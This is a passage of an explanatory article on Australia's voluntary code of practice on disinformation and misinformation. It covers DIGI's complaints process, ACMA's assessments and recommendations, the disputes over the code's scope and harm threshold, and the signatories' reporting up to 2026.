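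The signatories also promised to document the circumstances in which they could remove a non-compliant company from the code, but set no deadline for documenting them. Removal is the only penalty the code mentions. It would embarrass a company somewhat, but would otherwise only release it from commitments it could already leave by withdrawing.

DIGI opened a complaints portal in October 2021, about two months late. ACMA's *Digital platforms complaints process a positive step* (2021) welcomed it but expressed concern that DIGI would treat complaints about optional commitments differently. A complaints committee had to promptly investigate eligible complaints about mandatory outcomes, while DIGI would record those about optional outcomes in a database for review, normally every six months, as ACMA later described. The code's February text had made no such distinction, and the complaints facility's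 remit had covered all seven objectives and ten outcomes.

DIGI also had to set up a committee that would meet every six months to monitor signatories' progress. The code does not fix the number of independent members, so the signatories could be in the majority.

The first review of the code was due after twelve months, in February 2022, with further reviews every two years. DIGI and the signatories would take input from academics, civil society and government bodies, including ACMA. The code does not specify how they would decide on amendments.

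## First reactions and ACMA's 2021 assessment

ACMA and the communications minister welcomed the code on the day it launched. ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, called it a flexible and proportionate approach, and ACMA urged platforms to adopt every objective. Wright's *Aussie Disinformation Code gets rough start* (2021) reports that ACMA had criticised the October draft for lacking specific measures or targets. The final code had no targets either. ACMA may have softened its tone because the companies still had until May to choose their commitments.

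The minister, Paul Fletcher, was more guarded. He said in *New voluntary code on disinformation* (2021) that the government would be "watching carefully" to see whether the code worked, and would use ACMA's June report to help decide whether to do more. ACMA had no power to register the code, although some trade press reported that it had done so.

Reset Australia, which had made the most detailed criticisms of the draft, wanted the government to replace the code. In Reset Tech Australia's *Big Tech's 'Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation' is both pointless and shameless*, Chris Cooper argued that platforms' algorithms promote disinformation because it keeps users engaged. He concluded that companies have no commercial interest in stopping it and that nobody should trust a voluntary code. He called for an independent regulator that could audit algorithms, impose fines and secure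 access to data for researchers. DIGI had defended the code's flexibility on the grounds that platforms' business models vary. Cooper replied that governments regulate pharmaceuticals and aviation, which he said are at least as varied.

That comparison fits audits better than fines, because a regulator can examine what an algorithm promotes without judging whether each post is true. If it fined companies for carrying misinformation, it would have to decide what was false, unless it penalised only failures of process.

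DIGI's managing director, Sunita Bose, told Wright that media and advertising also regulate themselves through voluntary codes, and that an industry can amend a code more easily than parliament can amend a law. She said the Australian code improved on the European one because some commitments bound every signatory, including publishing policies on misinformation and letting users report it. DIGI therefore took a broad view from the start of what every signatory had to do, even though its nomination form had "Yes" filled in for only two measures. Bose also said that much of the code formalised existing practices, which helps explain why companies signed so readily but leaves it unclear what the code would change.

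Andrea Carson, a political scientist at La Trobe University, thought the code deserved a trial.

The signatories' initial reports and their choices of optional commitments appeared on 22 May 2021, according to DIGI's *Transparency reporting*. Gilbert + Tobin found that the companies mostly described how their existing policies fitted the code. The companies commonly used both staff and software to find false content, then removed or labelled it, or suspended accounts that repeatedly broke the rules.

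### ACMA's report to the government

ACMA delivered its assessment in June 2021, but the government did not publish it until 21 March 2022. For the report, ACMA had commissioned the News and Media Research Centre at the University of Canberra to study how Australians found and judged news and misinformation during the pandemic. The study combined statistical and qualitative evidence.

According to the report's summary, reprinted in *Disinfo*, 82 per cent of Australian adults reported experiencing misinformation about COVID-19 over the previous 18 months. Of these, 22 per cent reported experiencing "a lot" or "a great deal" of it online. These figures measure what respondents believed was misinformation. Someone who accepted a false cure would not have counted it, and someone who thought the pandemic was a hoax might have counted official advice.

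Belief in falsehoods was associated with high exposure to online misinformation and with distrust of news outlets or authoritative sources. It is hard to know which came first, since people who distrust the authorities may seek out such material. Misinformation typically began in small online conspiracy groups, and international influencers, local public figures and media coverage then amplified it. The code covered only part of this route because it excluded private messaging and most professional news.

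ACMA praised DIGI for bringing the industry together behind a single code, and said the public consultation had been meaningful and had clearly influenced the final text. Its main example was the code's extension to cover misinformation, which it considered an improvement on the EU code. This probably gives the consultation too much credit, since ACMA itself had asked for the change beforehand. ACMA also found that the code struck the balance the government wanted between action by platforms and freedom of expression.

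It was too early, ACMA thought, to judge the code's effect, because DIGI had not yet set up the complaints facility or finished its reporting guideline. ACMA made five recommendations:

1. The government should encourage DIGI to consider ACMA's findings when it reviewed the code in February 2022.
2. ACMA should continue its oversight and research, and report again by the end of the 2022–23 financial year.
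3. ACMA should have formal powers to gather information, including powers to make platforms keep records.
4. ACMA should have reserve powers to register industry codes, enforce them and set standards.
5. The government should consider an action group through which agencies, platforms, researchers and non-government organisations could share information.

The third and fourth recommendations would have restored much of what the government had dropped from the ACCC's plan in 2019. The main difference was that ACMA wanted a reserve power to enforce codes, to be used only if the voluntary arrangements failed.

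When the government released the report, it agreed to give ACMA both sets of powers, and Paul Fletcher (2022) promised legislation that year. Peter Lewis, who directed the Centre for Responsible Technology, called the announcement "well overdue" in the Australia Institute's *Disinformation is Our Burning Platform*. The government lost office in May without legislating. Comms Room's *Voluntary misinformation code's first review launched* reported that Michelle Rowland, the new communications minister, had criticised the former government for waiting nine months after ACMA's recommendation and until the last days of the parliament.

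In June 2022, DIGI replied to some of ACMA's objections, mainly those about the code's scope, in a discussion paper for the code's first review. ACMA answered in a submission the following month.

### Opt-in or opt-out

ACMA wanted every commitment to apply unless a signatory could show that the commitment was irrelevant to its services. DIGI refused, saying that five of the eight signatories had already adopted every measure and that flexibility had been key to getting such different companies to sign. ACMA understood DIGI to be suggesting that some signatories might leave if the rule changed.

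DIGI's figure does little to support its case. An opt-out rule would have changed almost nothing for the five companies that had adopted every commitment. The other three could have kept any exemption they had good reason for, and ACMA had found in 2021 that signatories' explanations for declining commitments were mostly appropriate. But there was a real risk that companies would leave, because any of them could withdraw without notice.

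ACMA also found that some signatories' commitments had changed between their first and second reports, and had to ask DIGI when. Neither DIGI's annual report nor the independent review of the companies' reports had mentioned the changes. DIGI offered to publish updated nomination forms each year and to require signatories to list the products they covered. ACMA supported both changes but pointed out that a company could still alter its commitments or withdraw between reports. It suggested a public register that DIGI would keep up to date.

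DIGI revised the code in December 2022 and kept the opt-in model. It also simplified reporting for platforms with fewer than one million monthly users, according to Mumbrella's *ABC urges ACMA to continuously drive participation in the misinformation code*. Companies that had not joined had told ACMA that the code's reporting duties discouraged them from doing so. Several non-signatories, including Reddit, Discord, Pinterest and Twitch, already had rules against misinformation. Twitch had become a signatory by September 2025.

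### The harm threshold

ACMA objected that the 2021 text left out harms that build up slowly, because it required a threat to be both serious and imminent. DIGI replied that it had based its definition on the ACCC's inquiry. It added that a platform can hardly foresee when many separate falsehoods on a topic will cause harm "years or decades away", as Comms Room quoted it. DIGI offered only a note explaining that accumulated harms could amount to a serious and imminent threat.

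Citing the ACCC was a weak argument, because the ACCC had justified its high threshold by the penalties it proposed, and DIGI's code had no penalties. UTS's *The DIGI code review* contrasts this reasoning with ACMA's view that a low threshold suited a voluntary code because platforms could match their response to the risk.

DIGI's argument that long-term harm is difficult to predict was stronger, and ACMA accepted it. But ACMA argued that platforms should not "wait and see" once they had identified a potentially harmful falsehood. Platforms already monitored emerging narratives, and in the previous year they had acted on false claims about vaccines, elections and climate change that probably fell below the code's threshold. ACMA therefore asked DIGI to delete "imminent" but keep "serious", because it still wanted a high bar for removing posts or banning users. Milder measures, such as promoting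 authoritative sources, might not require the harm to be serious.

More broadly, ACMA found little evidence that the code influenced the companies' decisions, since they often acted against content it did not cover. DIGI could fairly answer that the code was a minimum that companies were free to exceed, but a minimum they already exceed gives them no reason to improve.

ACMA largely won this dispute. The December 2022 revision replaced "imminent" with "credible", so the harm no longer has to be immediate.

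### Private messaging and news

ACMA agreed with DIGI that conversations between individuals and small groups should stay outside the code, but it wanted the code to cover large groups because a message to thousands of people is more like a broadcast. It also cited a 2022 survey in which 54 per cent of Australian Telegram users and 25 per cent of WhatsApp users relied on those services for news.

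DIGI said that existing law gave platforms no reason to undertake "voluntary intrusive monitoring" of private communications. ACMA disputed that monitoring was necessary. For instance, a service can limit how many times users forward a message without reading it or weakening its encryption. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had already committed to such measures for WhatsApp and Messenger under the EU's strengthened code of 2022. This makes DIGI's objection hard to sustain, at least for measures that do not depend on a message's content.

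The December 2022 revision still left out private messaging. ACMA again asked for it to be included in the code in its 2023 report, according to The Sizzle's *The Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation needs work*.

DIGI proposed to limit the code's exclusion for news to professional outlets, but ACMA preferred to remove the exclusion. It argued that an outlet's duty to be accurate does not relieve a platform of responsibility for spreading seriously harmful stories. ACMA also warned that DIGI's proposed test was too loose, because an outlet with no editorial standards could pass if it was editorially independent of the people it covered. A blogger might therefore qualify.

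### Complaints

In June 2021 ACMA objected that the code did not require each signatory to have a robust internal complaints process, which had been a particular concern of the ACCC's inquiry.

In October 2021, a week after the government criticised the platforms, DIGI announced its own facility for complaints about breaches of the code, according to ZDNet's *Tech giants expand Australian misinformation measures week after government criticism*. It also appointed independent members to help oversee the signatories. A reviewer, Hal Crawford, would check before publication that the companies' annual reports contained the required information, but would not assess the reports' quality or whether the companies had complied with the code.

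By 2 June 2022 the facility had received eight complaints and accepted none. All eight were about individual posts or other content, which it did not handle. ACMA said the lack of eligible complaints might mean that the code was working, that few people knew about the facility, or that its rules were too narrow. The eight rejections mainly suggest that the rules were too narrow, because the people who found the facility wanted help with particular content. Ordinary users also have little means of detecting a systemic breach.

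Every signatory to the code gave users a way to report content, but none published how many reports about misinformation it had received from Australians or how often it had acted on them.

An organisation with time to investigate could use the complaints facility more effectively. In November 2023, after a complaint from Reset Australia, the complaints committee removed X, formerly Twitter, as a signatory to the code, though the company faced no fine. The committee acted because X had left users without a way to report electoral misinformation before that year's referendum.

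### Missing performance indicators

ACMA's 2021 summary shows why the regulator wanted common measures. In 2020 Facebook removed more than 110,000 pieces of COVID-19 misinformation that came from Australian accounts, while Twitter removed 50 in the second half of the year. The difference might reflect the size of the services, their rules or how hard each company looked. Neither number measures how much misinformation remained, and both cover removals made before the code existed.

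ACMA asked each company to adopt performance indicators and asked the industry to agree on shared ones. DIGI issued reporting guidelines that Crawford had developed, but treated a framework of indicators as outside their scope. It also left reporting out of the 2022 review, saying that the arrangements were too new to assess and that it would examine them in 2024.

ACMA found that the second round of reports was clearer and included more Australian data, but still lacked measures the companies could use to track their own progress. It recommended learning from the EU's strengthened code, which requires signatories to report specified figures and descriptions under each commitment. The Sizzle reported that in 2023 ACMA still found it "impossible to assess" whether the companies' actions were achieving the intended outcomes.

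ACMA (2025) credited most signatories with modest improvements in its fourth report. ALIA West's *Summary 4th report to government* (2026), from a librarians' group, reproduces ACMA's count of the datasets in the companies' reports:

| Signatory | Datasets | Specific to Australia | Covering three years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Google | 60 | 45 | 0 |
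| Meta | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| Redbubble | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| TikTok | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| Twitch | 6 | 1 | 2 |

About two-thirds of the datasets were specific to Australia, which is progress on one of ACMA's complaints. But none of the 94 datasets from Google, Meta and TikTok covered three years, although all three companies had signed in 2021. The same report found that signatories were removing less misinformation in Australia. Some attributed this to better moderation, but they could equally have relaxed their rules or searched less thoroughly. Outsiders cannot tell which without consistent measures.

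In its fifth report, ACMA again called for standardised metrics and more comparable Australian data, according to Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*. By then the code had seven signatories.

### The position since 2024

The government's bill to give ACMA enforcement powers failed at the end of 2024, leaving DIGI's code as the only instrument governing misinformation and disinformation in Australia, according to UTS (2025). DIGI began its second review of the code in September 2025, and a separate UTS commentary (2025) said the main question was whether to remove misinformation from it. DIGI's consultation page, *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation Review* (2025), still gave no outcome in March 2026.
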